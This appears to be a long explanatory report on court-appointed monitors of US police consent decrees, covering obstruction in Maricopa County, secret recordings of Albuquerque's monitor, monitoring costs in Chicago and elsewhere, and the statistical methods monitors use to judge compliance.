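The Maricopa suit concerned deputies who stopped Latino people while looking for immigration violations. In December 2011, before the trial, Judge Snow barred deputies from detaining people based only on the belief that they were in the country unlawfully. Sheriff Joseph Arpaio knew about the order, and his lawyer and commanders told him how to follow it, but he changed nothing for 17 months. Snow (2016), in *Melendres, et al. v. Arpaio, et al*, attributed this to the notoriety and campaign donations that immigration enforcement brought the sheriff.

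The order for a monitor followed in October 2013. That same month Arpaio and his chief deputy, Gerard Sheridan, began disparaging it to their own officers, calling it "ludicrous" and "crap". In April 2014 the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona (2014) found that the two men had misdescribed its rulings in training or briefings, and that staff had seriously misunderstood the rulings as a result.

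The first big discovery came from a police call, without any help from the monitor. In the spring of 2014, Phoenix police responded to a call about Charley Armendariz, a deputy who had been an important witness at the trial. A search of his home on 1 May turned up thousands of video clips of traffic stops and about 500 driving licences. The sheriff's office had not given the plaintiffs any videos before the trial.

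At a hearing on 14 May, Snow told the office to agree with the monitor on a plan to collect other deputies' recordings quietly, so that nobody could get rid of incriminating ones first. The office broke this order the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Findings of Facts and Order Setting a Hearing for May 31, 2016* (2016). Sheridan told a subordinate to email 27 commanders asking for the recordings. He then met the monitor's team and agreed to question deputies without advance warning, but did not mention the email. Later that afternoon he told the monitor, falsely, that his subordinate had sent it without his knowledge.

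Snow concluded that the warning had led deputies to destroy problematic videos, partly by comparing the clips the email brought in with those the office already had. Reviewers had referred 370 of about 6,700 clips from Armendariz or the office's human-smuggling unit, or 5.5%, for a second review because of possible misconduct. The email brought in 2,163 clips from everyone else, and 30 of those, or 1.4%, went to a second review. These figures alone do not prove that deputies destroyed evidence, since Armendariz may have behaved worse than his colleagues. But Snow also did not believe several members of the smuggling unit who claimed to have made few recordings or none, because the unit had instructions to film stops whenever possible.

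The office produced other evidence late. In February 2015 Snow gave it until the 27th, just over two weeks, to produce documents for a contempt hearing. Nobody asked one sergeant to look for his documents until 7 April. Staff searched his current computer six days later, but not the one he had used in the smuggling unit. They searched a lieutenant's documents only the day before his deposition in mid-April. When the hearing opened, about seven weeks after the deadline, the office had still not produced everything.

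The monitor's access mattered most that July, after a sergeant tried to hand in 1,459 identity documents for destruction. A supervisor in the property department refused to take them and reported the attempt. The office's internal investigators opened a case, but Sheridan suspended it. He later testified that he had expected the monitor's team to "overreact and create a huge problem".

On 17 July, staff met with the office's lawyer to rehearse their answers for the monitor's next visit. Three days later, one of the monitor's team asked whether any new identity documents had turned up, and Captain Steven Bailey said no. Bailey testified that the lawyer, who was sitting beside him, had told him to give that answer. Two days after that, the team asked a lieutenant the same question, and the lieutenant told them about the documents. A monitor who could speak only to people chosen by the sheriff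 might never have heard the true answer.

On the same visit, the monitor found 50 hard drives in the property and evidence department. They came from Dennis Montgomery, a paid informant who claimed to have files taken from the CIA. Montgomery had also given Arpaio a theory that Snow was part of a conspiracy against the sheriff. Two former National Security Agency specialists had already told the office that the files were fraudulent. In April Snow had personally ordered Arpaio to preserve and hand over everything connected with Montgomery. Arpaio agreed in court to pass on the order but did nothing. After the monitor's discoveries, Snow sent US marshals to take custody of the drives and the identity documents.

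Snow held 21 days of hearings. On 13 May 2016 he found Arpaio in civil contempt on all three charges and Sheridan on two. The charges against Arpaio included ignoring the 2011 injunction and breaking the order about the videos. Snow also found that both men had deliberately made false statements under oath.

### Secret recordings in Albuquerque

When the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico (2015) approved Albuquerque's decree, it described the monitor, James Ginger, as "the eyes and ears of the Court". On 18 March 2016, after a site visit, Ginger met police commanders and the city attorney, Jessica Hernandez. Assistant Chief Robert Huntsman secretly recorded the meeting on his body camera. Ginger was angry because he believed Hernandez had blamed him in front of the city council for the failure of reform so far. He said the police were going to be "collateral damage" in the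 dispute.

The city kept the recording for more than 19 months. On 31 October 2017, shortly before an election and the monitor's next report, it asked Judge Brack for a hearing on whether Ginger was biased. It also released nine minutes of the video to the public. The version it gave Brack lasted 14 minutes. The extra five minutes showed a cordial conversation, which contradicted Huntsman's sworn statement that he had started recording because Ginger was becoming irritated.

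Brack refused the request on 16 November and found that Ginger's anger did not show disqualifying bias. Pete Dinelli, a former city councillor who blogs about Albuquerque politics, published a transcript of the ruling. In *Public Humiliation in Denying Motion*, Dinelli (2017) quotes Brack as saying the city's actions could be "construed as an attempt to undermine and intimidate the monitor". In the written order, Brack warned that secret recording "chills the possibility of candid communication" and told the city to hand over any other secret recordings of the monitor, the monitor's team or the court.

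Hernandez had assured Brack that there were none, but the city had secretly recorded 12 meetings over two years, as Dinelli (2018) reported in *City and APD Dodge Federal Court Sanctions*. The March 2016 recording lasted 45 minutes, so Brack had seen less than a third of it (Dinelli, 2018, *Sleazier than thought; Hernandez and Huntsman gave judge only partial video*). A new city administration promised to stop the practice, and the court imposed no sanctions.

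The city was entitled to question its monitor's fairness, and the decree set out a procedure for raising concerns about his work. Brack reminded Ginger's team of its duty to be courteous. The recordings threatened the willingness of police and monitors to speak openly to each other, which no access clause can guarantee. The damage did not prevent full compliance, and the decree ended in May 2025, according to PORAC's *Albuquerque, New Mexico* (2025).

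### How far a judge will go

A monitor whose request is refused can ask again, ask someone else or criticise the department in a public report. If that fails, the monitor or one of the parties has to go to the judge. These cases show how long each step can take.

| Response | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Maricopa, identity documents | Two days from the false answer to the true one |
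| Adverse report | Maricopa, regular reports | At least 21 business days between draft and filing |
| Motion to the judge | Albuquerque, city's motion about the monitor | 16 days |
| Motion to the judge | Chicago, camera policy | Five to six months |
| Civil contempt | Maricopa, order about the videos | Two years from the violation to the finding |
| Wider court control | Maricopa, second injunction | About ten weeks after the contempt finding |

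Informal requests work quickly when somebody is willing to answer. But the monitor's requests for the Montgomery material did not produce the hard drives, and the team learned of them only because it visited in person. Adverse reports had little effect on Arpaio. The monitor pointed out flaws in the office's internal investigations early on, and Snow found that the office never corrected them.

The sheriff's office had a lawful way to resist. In an order on internal investigations, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona confirmed that the monitor must have "complete access" but let the office file objections if it thought the monitor was going too far. Sheridan could have asked the judge whether he had to disclose the identity documents, but he suspended the investigation instead.

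Civil contempt did not solve the problem either, because Arpaio faced few personal consequences. The county paid for the remedies, and as an elected official he was exempt from the office's disciplinary rules. In July 2016 the *Second Amended Second Supplemental Permanent Injunction/Judgement Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2016) widened the court's control. The new remedies included an independent authority to investigate and discipline the sheriff's employees, but not the sheriff himself.

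On 19 August Snow referred Arpaio, Sheridan, Bailey and the office's lawyer to another judge for possible criminal contempt, writing that the court had no other way left to make Arpaio comply. Voters removed Arpaio from office that November. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2017) convicted him of criminal contempt for disobeying the 2011 injunction, not for hiding evidence from the monitor. President Trump pardoned him in August 2017, before he was sentenced.

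### What stayed hidden

The monitor could not get some evidence, even with the backing of a determined judge. Some of the sheriff's staff had not replied to the email about the videos ten months after it was sent. One sergeant admitted that he had often destroyed recordings of his encounters with the public, and nobody could establish what they had shown. Seized identity documents and number plates were still turning up in the sheriff's buildings in the winter of 2015–16, more than two years after the judge had ordered full access.

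The people with the most at stake were those deputies had illegally detained. The sheriff's office could not work out how many people it had stopped or arrested during the 17 months when Arpaio ignored the injunction. The county and the plaintiffs negotiated a plan to compensate some of them, but Snow expected many to receive nothing.

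## What does monitoring cost, and who pays?

The city or county under oversight pays all the costs. Quoted totals usually combine the monitor's fees, the department's own spending on reform, and the cost of officers' time spent on training and paperwork. Maricopa County puts the cost of its entire case since 2013, including lawyers and the sheriff's own spending, at roughly $350 million, and the monitor's fees make up less than a tenth of that. But Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona said, in remarks published by House Republicans, that the monitor "has cost $350 million in taxpayer dollars".

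### Chicago's $700 million

Chicago's 11-member monitoring team cost the city $28.6 million from 2019 to 2025, according to WTTW News' *Taxpayers Paid $28.6M Over 7 Years for Chicago's Police Monitors* (2026). That averages about $4.1 million a year, and the 2025 bill was $4.7 million. The decree requires the city to keep paying for as long as the decree lasts. Chicago also paid two private law firms $9.8 million through November 2024 to represent it in the case.

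PORAC says Chicago spent $700 million in the first six years of the decree. The monitoring team's fees for 2019 to 2024 came to $23.9 million, which is only 3.4% of the city's spending if PORAC's total is right.

PORAC probably has the total wrong. Its footnote leads to WTTW's coverage, where the closest figure is the $667 million Chicago budgeted for the decree from 2020 to 2024. WTTW News' *As Police Reform Stalls, Chicago's Financial Commitment to Implementing Consent Decree* (2024) compared the budgets with the city's audited accounts and found that the city left a quarter of the money unspent each year. Chicago therefore spent about $500 million, and the fees were about 5% of that. PORAC also writes that decrees often cost between $3 million and $10 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with a Chicago figure of more than $110 million a year.

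Even $500 million may be far too high, because the city counts a wide range of spending as reform. Its 2025 budget for "constitutional policing and reform" included a $75 million federal grant for security at the Democratic National Convention, $11 million of which the city used to buy a helicopter. The budget director defended the label. WTTW News' *40% of Jobs Charged with Implementing Chicago's Court-Ordered Police Reforms Are Vacant* reports that audited accounts for 2024 show at least $12.4 million in direct spending on the decree across five city departments. A year of the monitor's fees equals about a third of that narrower figure, so the fees are a small share of the cost only if reform is defined broadly.

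Officers' time is the hardest cost to find in these accounts. The city already pays an officer's salary, so a day in a training class adds nothing to the budget, but it takes the officer off patrol. Chicago's police superintendent did the reverse in 2022, when he decided to move 46 employees to patrol shifts. He fired the head of the reform office, Bob Boik, for warning that the move would violate the decree. Counting budgeted jobs does not measure officers' time either, because many of the jobs can be unfilled. In December 2025, 179 of the 439 positions that Chicago had assigned specifically to the decree were vacant.

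### Fees in other places

*Joint Statement from Chairman Thomas Galvin and Vice Chair Kate Brophy McGee* puts the monitor's fees in Maricopa County at more than $30 million by November 2025. Galvin and Brophy McGee, two leaders of the county's governing board, want the oversight to end, but the bills support their figure. The monitor's firm, Warshaw & Associates, charged the county $211,440 for professional services in January 2022 (*Invoice*, 2022), a rate of about $2.5 million a year. Receipts cited in Fronteras Desk's *MCSO Monitor Costs County Hundreds Of Thousands Every Month* averaged a quarter of a million dollars a month around 2017.

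Oakland paid about $1 million a year for federal oversight of its police, according to KTVU's *Civil rights attorneys say end to OPD federal oversight is historic accomplishment*. Court orders from the summer of 2017 are consistent with that figure. Judge Thelton Henderson (2017) approved $81,670 for June, including $12,500 for the compliance director, and $99,394 for July.

| Place | Years | Monitor's fees | Per year |
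|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2019–2025 | $28.6 million | $4.1 million |
| Maricopa County | 2014–2025 | More than $30 million | About $2.5 million |
| Oakland | 2003–2026 | About $23 million, if the yearly rate held throughout | About $1 million |

This table excludes PORAC's totals for Seattle (more than $200 million), New Orleans (about $150 million) and Cleveland (more than $60 million) because they cover the whole cost of each decree. The totals are also rough. The Marshall Project's *Federal Oversight of Police Has Cost Cleveland Millions* (2022) had already reported $60 million for Cleveland more than three years before PORAC did. For New Orleans, the Office of Rep. Andy Biggs' *Congressman Biggs's Monitor Accountability Act Introduced in the U.S. Senate* (2026) estimates $100 million, a third less than PORAC's figure.

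Compliance seems to cost smaller departments more per officer. Early spending was $7,232 per officer in Cleveland and $5,668 in New Orleans, but $2,141 in Chicago, according to CBS News.

### What the Maricopa sheriff charged to the case

In September 2024 Judge Snow ordered a review of the sheriff's compliance costs, because the office had been reporting large totals without explaining them. The monitor chose the analysts: William Ansbrow, a former budget director of Rochester, New York, and Eric Melancon, who had worked on decree compliance for the Baltimore and New Orleans police. The sheriff's office missed its first deadline but eventually supplied more than 8,900 files, including a raw ledger of over 125,000 entries that the analysts had to sort out themselves.

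Snow published the analysts' report with the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Order* (2025) on 8 October 2025. It covers $226 million that the office had charged to the case since 2014, excluding legal costs and the monitor's fees. The analysts accepted that the office had spent the money, but not that the court's orders had required it to. They judged $63 million (28%) properly charged and $112 million (50%) wrongly charged. The other $51 million (22%) was for staff and other costs that the office had failed to divide between the case and its ordinary work.

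Most of the disputed money went on staff, though the report also lists an $11,000 golf cart and $7,000 of cable television. The largest item was more than $57 million for extra patrol supervisors. Snow's orders limited how many deputies one supervisor could oversee, but the analysts found that the office had already met that limit before the orders existed. Of the 209 positions charged to the case at the start of the 2025 fiscal year, the analysts could attribute only 55 to the orders, ProPublica reported. Another 70 involved some compliance work, but the office had no method for recording how much. The true cost could therefore be between $63 million and about $114 million.

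The county had reasons to count more spending as compliance costs. Arizona's constitution caps county spending, but the cost of obeying a federal court judgment can fall outside the cap. Each salary that the sheriff moved from the general fund to the case left room under the cap for other spending. The analysts concluded that the county had exceeded the cap by at least $13 million in fiscal year 2022. A high total also helped the county's leaders argue in public that the oversight should end.

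The monitor had an interest too, because those leaders were using the sheriff's figures against him, and he picked the people who checked the figures. As a remedy, Snow offered to let the county and the sheriff answer each of the report's 38 findings, with a court-appointed master to settle any substantial disagreement. Their lawyers asked for the chance to challenge the findings and got it, but then dropped the challenge because of the "unnecessary" expense. The county argued that its bookkeeping was a local matter and that the sheriff does not violate any Latino driver's constitutional rights by buying a golf cart. The county may be right about the court's jurisdiction, but that would not show that the sheriff's figures were accurate.

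County leaders kept citing the cost of the case. At a hearing in January 2026, Snow told them that they could not use his order "as both a sword and a shield", according to Phoenix New Times' *Judge tells county to show math on sheriff compliance costs*. He said he could not stop them from making inaccurate statements but could require them to justify their numbers. This review and Chicago's helicopter are reasons to put little trust in a police department's own figure for the cost of its oversight until someone independent has checked it.

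### Who gains from delay

A city has to pay a monitor it cannot dismiss, and the monitor earns more for every year the department remains out of compliance. Anne Kirkpatrick, a former Oakland police chief, described her city's monitorship as a million-dollar-a-year contract and asked, "Where is the incentive to find you in compliance?" Police Magazine's editorial *Who Monitors the Consent Decree Monitors* (2021) quotes her and calls monitoring a growing "industry". Galvin has asked much the same about Maricopa County's monitor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supervisors call for end to $353M oversight of sheriff's office*.

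The incentive is real, but there is little evidence that monitors act on it. At a congressional hearing on the Maricopa case, county supervisor Debbie Lesko said she could point to examples of the monitor shifting standards but gave none, Courthouse News reported. A lawyer from the Goldwater Institute, which supports the county's bid to end the oversight, said it was "hard to say" whether the standards had shifted.

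The monitor's workload in Maricopa did grow, largely because of the sheriff's office. Snow added duties after finding Arpaio in contempt in 2016, and again after finding a later sheriff, Paul Penzone, in contempt in 2022 over a backlog of misconduct investigations. Robert Warshaw, who leads the Maricopa team, also monitored the Oakland police. He praised them for reaching "a significant milestone" in compliance while he was still being paid to monitor them, which is not what Kirkpatrick's theory predicts.

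PORAC complains that monitors profit by refusing to find departments compliant, but a monitor who wanted a long contract could also get one by being lenient about delay. Chicago's monitoring team has never asked the judge to punish the city for its slow progress, although reform groups have pleaded for it. Barry Friedman, who co-wrote the toolkit, told WTTW and ProPublica that he was baffled by this, given how much the city was paying. The city's own choices offer a simpler explanation for much of the delay. Leaving reform jobs vacant saves the city money on salaries, but each extra year under the decree costs it another $4.7 million in fees at the 2025 rate.

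### Limiting the bill

The Justice Department's 2021 rules already call for annual fee caps in new decrees. Rep. Andy Biggs's Monitor Accountability Act would require caps whenever a federal court appoints a monitor over a state or local agency. It would also limit monitors to five years under the same order and bar courts from replacing them with someone from the same employer, according to his office's *US House Passes Congressman Biggs's Monitor Accountability Act*. Monitors would have to account publicly for their fees. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 204 on 14 May 2026, according to PolicyRisk, and the White House endorsed it in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). Senator John Kennedy introduced a companion bill in June.

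An annual cap on fees lowers each year's bill, but the monitor still earns more by staying another year. The five-year limit does more to discourage delay, because a monitor who cannot stay for a sixth year has no reason to prolong the work into one. But if a new team takes over, the city pays for it to learn the department, and the limit means a stubborn police chief can try to outlast a strict monitor.

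A fixed budget for the whole job would reverse the incentive, since the monitor would lose money on every additional year. But it would also reward the monitor for approving reforms too early or auditing too few cases, and a hostile department could raise the monitor's costs by obstructing its work. The Maricopa sheriff's office hid evidence and answered requests late, and under a fixed budget the monitor would have had to pay for the extra work this caused.

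Court approval of invoices protects the monitor better than it protects taxpayers. In Oakland, Henderson reviewed each month's bills, paid them from a court account and gave the city 14 days to refill it. The city therefore could not punish an unwelcome report by withholding payment. But the judge may be the only person who knows what the money bought. Maricopa's monitor sends detailed invoices only to Snow, and the one county official who may look at them cannot share their contents, according to the Goldwater Institute. The January 2022 invoice charges for 704.8 hours at $300 each. It lists more than a dozen kinds of work, including "Invoice Preparations", but doesn't give the time spent on any of them. Chicago's team publishes its bills, and there is no obvious reason other monitors could not do the same after removing confidential details.

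Police Magazine proposes replacing private monitors with Justice Department lawyers. It says most of these lawyers earn less than a tenth of the $2 million a year that some monitors make. That money usually pays for a team, so comparing it with one lawyer's salary is unfair. The hours on the Maricopa invoice, for example, equal about four people working full time. Still, $300 an hour is a high rate, and public employees would probably cost less.

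The larger problem with the magazine's proposal is that the Justice Department is usually a party to the case, and its position can change with the administration. In 2026 it supported Maricopa County's attempt to end court supervision, which Snow rejected in September, according to ABC News' *Judge rejects bid to release Arizona sheriff's office from supervision* (2026). If the monitors had been Justice Department lawyers, Snow would have had to get his facts from people whose superiors wanted the case closed. Monitors on the court's own staff would avoid that conflict, but Congress would have to fund them or let courts bill the cities.

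### The price of misconduct

PORAC's broader objection is that decrees use money a city could spend on its residents. Defenders of decrees reply that misconduct costs money too. Oakland North's *Oakland police meet 51 settlement goals* (2026) reports that Oakland paid $10.9 million to settle the lawsuit that led to its oversight. That sum would cover almost 11 years of the monitor's fees. Chicago's misconduct settlements regularly exceed $80 million a year. Before the city's decree took effect, Eddie Johnson, then its police superintendent, predicted that better training would reduce lawsuits.

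At the 2025 rate, Chicago's monitor would pay for itself if the decree cut those settlements by about 6%. The wider reform budget is much harder to justify this way, because Chicago's 2026 spending plan put $123.3 million into constitutional policing, more than the city would save by eliminating $80 million in settlements. But some of that money pays for training and supervision that the city would need without a decree. Snow made a similar point about Maricopa County, where state law already required some of the spending that the sheriff blamed on the court.

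Chicago had no visible savings after more than five years of monitoring. ProPublica and WTTW found that settlements were still running above $80 million. Some of that money goes to people wrongly convicted long ago, so the total would fall slowly even if officers' conduct had improved.

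## How does a monitor decide whether a department complies?

Most decrees say little about how a monitor should test compliance. Baltimore's provides that "no specific numerical test shall be required". Barge and colleagues explain that the parties often could not write the tests in advance, because the right test depends on policies, records and computer systems that the department has yet to create. Monitors therefore work out the tests as they go, in consultation with the city and the Justice Department.

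### Turning a paragraph into a test

Suppose a decree requires thorough investigations of complaints against officers. The monitoring team breaks this down into questions a reviewer can answer from a case file. Some are quick to check, such as whether the file contains the body-camera footage. Others take judgement, such as whether the investigators looked hard enough for witnesses. The reviewer may also grade the whole investigation from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), using a written description of each grade, and explain the grade in a few sentences. Because every reviewer fills in the same form, the team can report that, say, 96% of investigations met the requirement.

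Someone still has to decide whether 96% compliance is enough. Some monitors have relied on their own experience, which critics call "finger-in-the-wind" monitoring. Officers and residents cannot see how such a monitor reached a conclusion, and the department does not learn how to check itself after the monitor leaves. A fixed pass mark is clearer, but it can give perverse results. A department could pass with 96% even though one of the failures involved a death. Another could miss the mark by one point even though its own supervisors had found and disciplined every officer who broke the rules.

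Baltimore's monitoring team uses pass marks only as a starting point. If the department scores 95% or above, the team finds initial compliance unless other evidence strongly contradicts this. If it scores below 85%, the team withholds compliance unless other evidence is definitely favourable. Between those marks, the team decides based on how serious the failures were, whether the department caught and corrected them itself, and whether it is improving. This seems better than a hunch or a rigid threshold, though it leaves the monitor plenty of discretion in the middle range.

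### Three levels of compliance

Maggie Hickey, the lawyer who leads Chicago's monitoring team, grades each paragraph of the city's decree at three levels. According to her *Independent Monitoring Report 13* (2026), a paragraph usually reaches preliminary compliance when the city has written an acceptable policy, and secondary compliance when it has trained its staff on that policy. The usual target is for 95% of staff to complete the training. A paragraph reaches full compliance when officers follow the policy in practice. The city has to prove each step, so a paragraph counts as not in compliance until the monitor has seen enough evidence.

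Scores from different cities are not comparable because the labels and scales vary. Chicago's police department calls the top level operational compliance, meaning compliance shown in officers' daily conduct. Cleveland's monitor has used the same term for the second-highest of four grades, given to a reform that is in place but not yet shown to work. Baltimore's scale runs from 0 to 5, and the monitor gives a 5 only to whole sections of the decree, not to single paragraphs.

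Paragraph 198 of Chicago's decree shows how the compliance levels work. It requires the department to teach officers what injuries a Taser can cause and to teach them to consider the suspected offence before using one. The written Taser policy has been in force since at least February 2020. By the end of 2025 the department had reached secondary compliance with the paragraph, and 95% of officers had completed a 2024 Taser course.

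The city argued that it had earned full compliance too. Internal reviewers examine Taser discharges, except in some serious cases, which go to a civilian oversight office. The city said the reviewers' 2024 report listed no officer who had needed correcting on the points in paragraph 198. Hickey did not grant full compliance. A clean record could mean either that officers are careful with Tasers or that reviewers are lenient. But Hickey had just granted full compliance on a paragraph about pepper spray because officers seldom used it and reviewers had seldom needed to correct them about verbal warnings. The city had some reason to ask why similar evidence was not enough for Tasers.

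### Chicago's scores since 2021

In October 2026 two Chicago news outlets ran very different but accurate headlines about the same monitoring report. *CPD reaches preliminary compliance with 99% of federal consent decree requirements* (Hecke, 2026) gave the share of consent decree paragraphs for which the department had at least a policy. WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026) gave the share that officers were following in practice.

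In June 2021, Chicago reached some level of compliance with just over half of its decree for the first time (266 of 519 paragraphs), according to WTTW News' *Monitoring Team ‘Encouraged’ by Chicago Police Reform Efforts, Despite Ongoing Data Issues*. Two years later, it had some level of compliance with 85% of paragraphs but full compliance with only 33 of 552, according to WTTW News' *Maggie Hickey*, a page collecting its stories about the monitor. The 2024 figures come from WTTW News' *After 6 Years, CPD Now in Compliance With 16% of Consent Decree*, and the mid-2025 figures come from the Chicago Police Department.

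| Position at the end of | At least a policy | At least trained | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 51% | – | – |
| June 2023 | 85% | – | 6% |
| June 2024 | – | – | 9% |
| December 2024 | – | – | 16% |
| June 2025 | 94% | 66% | 23% |
| December 2025 | 97% | 72% | 26% |
| June 2026 | 99% | 78% | 34% |

The figures from 2025 onwards cover the decree's 552 original paragraphs, and the 2024 figures may use a slightly different base. The parties later added a section on street stops and pat-downs. Across all 609 paragraphs now under review, full compliance in June 2026 was 32%, the figure WTTW used.

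Progress toward full compliance, the top level, has been uneven. In the second half of 2024, 42 paragraphs reached it, according to the Independent Monitoring Team's *Independent Monitoring Report 11* (2025). Only 18 did in the second half of 2025, and another 42 did in the first half of 2026. Of the original paragraphs, 364 have yet to reach it. The city would need more than four years to finish them at the faster rate and about ten at the slower one. It must then stay in compliance for one or two years. These are not forecasts, because the remaining paragraphs may be the hardest, or one good data system may provide the proof for dozens of them at once.

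### Why policies run ahead of practice

A department has to write a policy before it can train officers on it, so a high first score and a low third score are normal in the early years of a decree. When Chicago's full compliance stood at 6%, Angel Novalez, then the department's head of reform, told ABC7 Chicago, "You have to walk that policy walk." After seven years, the gap between Chicago's first and third scores was still 65 percentage points.

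A small team at headquarters can write a policy, and one policy can satisfy several paragraphs of a consent decree, but changing what officers do takes supervisors with enough time to supervise. Chicago's supervisors told the monitor that staff shortages and heavy workloads kept them from going to scenes, mentoring officers and finishing evaluations on time. The unit that reviews uses of force had a backlog of 5,721 reviews at the end of 2025, down from 8,252 six months earlier. If nobody reviews an officer's use of force for months, the officer gets no prompt correction.

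Training officers on a policy does not ensure that they follow it either. By the end of 2025, Chicago had reached secondary compliance with three paragraphs about body cameras, and the city reported that 95% of officers had completed the online course. Yet violating the camera policy was still among the most common reasons reviewers corrected officers.

A low score for full compliance can also understate what has changed, because a department may be doing what the decree requires without being able to prove it. Chicago's decree entitles officers to a counselling appointment within two weeks. The city says that it meets this deadline and that its reporting dashboard does not yet reflect the records correctly. In some cases, no test exists yet. The Illinois attorney general's office wrote in April 2026 that it and the city had "begun to focus" on how to measure reforms in practice, which is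 late for a decree in its eighth year. The table shows that Chicago wrote its policies long before it could show that officers followed them, but not how much of the remaining gap comes from bad policing and how much from poor records or late tests.

### What a sample can prove

A busy department may record thousands of stops or uses of force a year, each with reports and footage. Monitors usually cannot review them all, so they draw a random sample. According to Barge and colleagues, estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level takes 218 files out of 500, 323 out of 2,000 or 377 out of 20,000. The required sample barely grows once the total is large. A team that accepts a margin of 10 points and 90% confidence, which Barge and colleagues consider the usual minimum in social science, needs only 60 files out of 500.

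These margins matter when a department is close to the pass mark. Suppose a decree requires 95% of use-of-force reports to be complete, and 92 of 100 randomly chosen reports are. The department seems to have failed by three points, but another 100 reports might have given a different result. The standard error, which measures how much results typically vary between samples, is the square root of 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 100, or about 2.7 percentage points.

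A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. It extends about two standard errors in each direction. The Wilson method, which works better for rates near 100%, gives a range here of about 85% to 96%. This sample cannot show whether the department is meeting the standard or falling well short of it.

Now suppose the team reviews 400 reports and 368 are complete. The rate is still 92%, but the range narrows to between about 89% and 94%. The required 95% lies outside it, so the department fails. The team has had to read four times as many files to make the range half as wide. (Both calculations assume that the department has far more reports than the team reads.)

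A decree that sets a percentage should also specify whether the city must prove compliance or the monitor must prove failure. If the city must prove that its true rate is above 95%, the whole range of rates consistent with the sample has to lie above 95%. With a sample of 100, 99 complete reports would not be enough, because the range would start just below 95%. With a sample of 400, the city would need 389 complete reports. If the monitor had to prove failure, 92 out of 100 would count as a pass. Baltimore's flexible pass marks do not remove this uncertainty, since the range for 92 out of 100 covers the entire middle band from 85% to 95%. This is another reason to look at how serious the failures were.

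A simple random sample can also miss the cases that matter most. Police departments often sort force into three levels, and the lowest is by far the most common, so a random sample may include hardly any of the most serious incidents. Monitors can sample each level separately and weight the results to estimate the overall compliance rate. When officers rarely use a type of force, monitors can review every case. This removes sampling error, but with so few cases, a single failure can change the percentage a lot.

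Confidence intervals also don't account for disagreement among reviewers. One reviewer may think that two phone calls were a reasonable search for witnesses, while another expects a visit to every house on the street. Barge and colleagues advise having all the reviewers first grade the same few test files and compare their answers.

Reviews are also slow because the team has to wait for the department to finish its own investigations, then read the files, write a draft and hear the parties' comments. By the time the team reports on a calendar year, the earliest incidents may be almost two years old. Monitors can shorten the delay by reviewing shorter periods and by telling the department about problems before they finish the report.

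### Measuring results

A department can follow a decree's procedures and still police badly. For example, many decrees require a board of senior officers to review uses of force. No federal law requires such a board, and officers could use force lawfully without one. They could also keep using force unlawfully while the board met every month. Monitors therefore also use outcome measures, which track results such as injuries.

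Cleveland's decree requires data on mental-health crisis calls, which the monitor uses to track how many people in crisis officers direct to health care instead of the courts, and how often and why officers use force on them. Baltimore's monitor calculates how often frisks find weapons. Officers may frisk only someone they reasonably suspect is armed, so if very few frisks find a weapon, officers are probably acting on weak grounds. To study racial bias in stops, a monitor can use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much race affects the chance of being stopped after accounting for differences in local crime and income.

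Decrees differ in how much weight they give to outcomes. Newark must meet the decree's requirements and also show "sustained and continuing improvement in constitutional policing" on its outcome measures. New Orleans could qualify for release either by complying with every paragraph or by showing improved outcomes. Several monitors report injuries to officers and members of the public even where the decree does not require it, because residents and officers both care about these injuries.

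Chicago's monitor surveys residents every two years. Trust in the police was 37% in 2020, 20% in 2022 and 35% in 2024, so it had not risen overall while the department was writing most of its new policies. But a department cannot learn from a survey which of its practices to change.

Monitors pair outcome measures with file reviews because each covers a weakness of the other. The count of force incidents includes every recorded case but does not show whether the force was justified. A file review can show that, but usually only for a sample. Decrees generally require officers to use force lawfully, not to use it less. A falling count might mean that officers are calming more situations, and that explanation is more convincing if injuries do not rise. The count might also fall because officers are making fewer arrests or leaving incidents out of their reports.

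A rising count is just as ambiguous. In Chicago, force reports rose between 2023 and 2024 by 23% according to one figure in Hickey's report and 30% according to another. In a preliminary analysis, the department attributed the increase partly to clearer reporting rules and partly to the return of normal activity after the pandemic. It also found that assaults on officers had risen by 16%. About 10% of the 2024 reports involved emergency handcuffing but no reported force. Hickey said she would closely examine how the department dealt with the increase, but she did not treat it as proof of failure.

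### When the scores mislead

Measuring compliance as a percentage of paragraphs gives minor duties the same weight as serious ones. In Chicago, a paragraph requiring regular meetings between city departments counts as much as one about when officers may use force. The section on recruitment, hiring and promotion barely affects the total because it has 12 paragraphs, compared with 139 in the section on accountability, even though promotions determine who will supervise everyone else.

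Barge and colleagues recommend reporting progress by section for this reason. At the end of 2025, Chicago was in full compliance with 46 of its 96 paragraphs on force but only 5 of the 57 street-stop paragraphs then under review. The overall figure of 25% hid that difference. Section scores still count every paragraph equally, so readers also need the monitor's written account of what remains undone.

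Under-reporting is harder to deal with because officers write most of the records the monitor relies on. If an officer punches someone and files no force report, the incident is missing from the files the monitor samples. The department's count of force incidents goes down, and the share of files that pass may go up. A department that persuades its officers to report honestly will look worse for a while, as Chicago may have after it revised its forms in 2023.

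Monitors respond in part by asking for clearer forms and definitions. Chicago police initially record any movement near a person's neck as a chokehold and check later, so the department worries that it counts too many. Monitors also insist on raw data and complete files instead of the department's summaries. Complaints from the public can point to force that officers did not record, and officers can report one another. Chicago's policy requires records of how the department supports officers who report a colleague's excessive force, but the city had not given the monitor those records by the end of 2025. All these checks depend on someone recording or reporting the incident.

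A city can also meet a target without achieving its purpose. Chicago's decree requires meetings between city departments at least once a quarter. The city holds them more often and considers itself fully compliant, but the monitor has asked for evidence that the meetings achieve something. Asking for such evidence is the usual response to box-ticking, and a sensible one, but it comes close to adding a requirement to the decree, which monitors are not allowed to do.

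Hickey has sometimes accepted procedure as evidence of results. One paragraph requires Chicago's force policies to promote trust between officers and residents. She found full compliance after examining how the department consulted residents and used their comments. The attorney general's office urged her and the department to find specific ways to assess whether the policies build trust. The criticism is fair, because residents can be consulted about a policy without trusting the officers who apply it.

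These examples don't show that Chicago deliberately gamed its scores. A city under a decree has an incentive to submit the evidence that is easiest to produce, and a training record is easier to produce than proof that policing has changed on the street.

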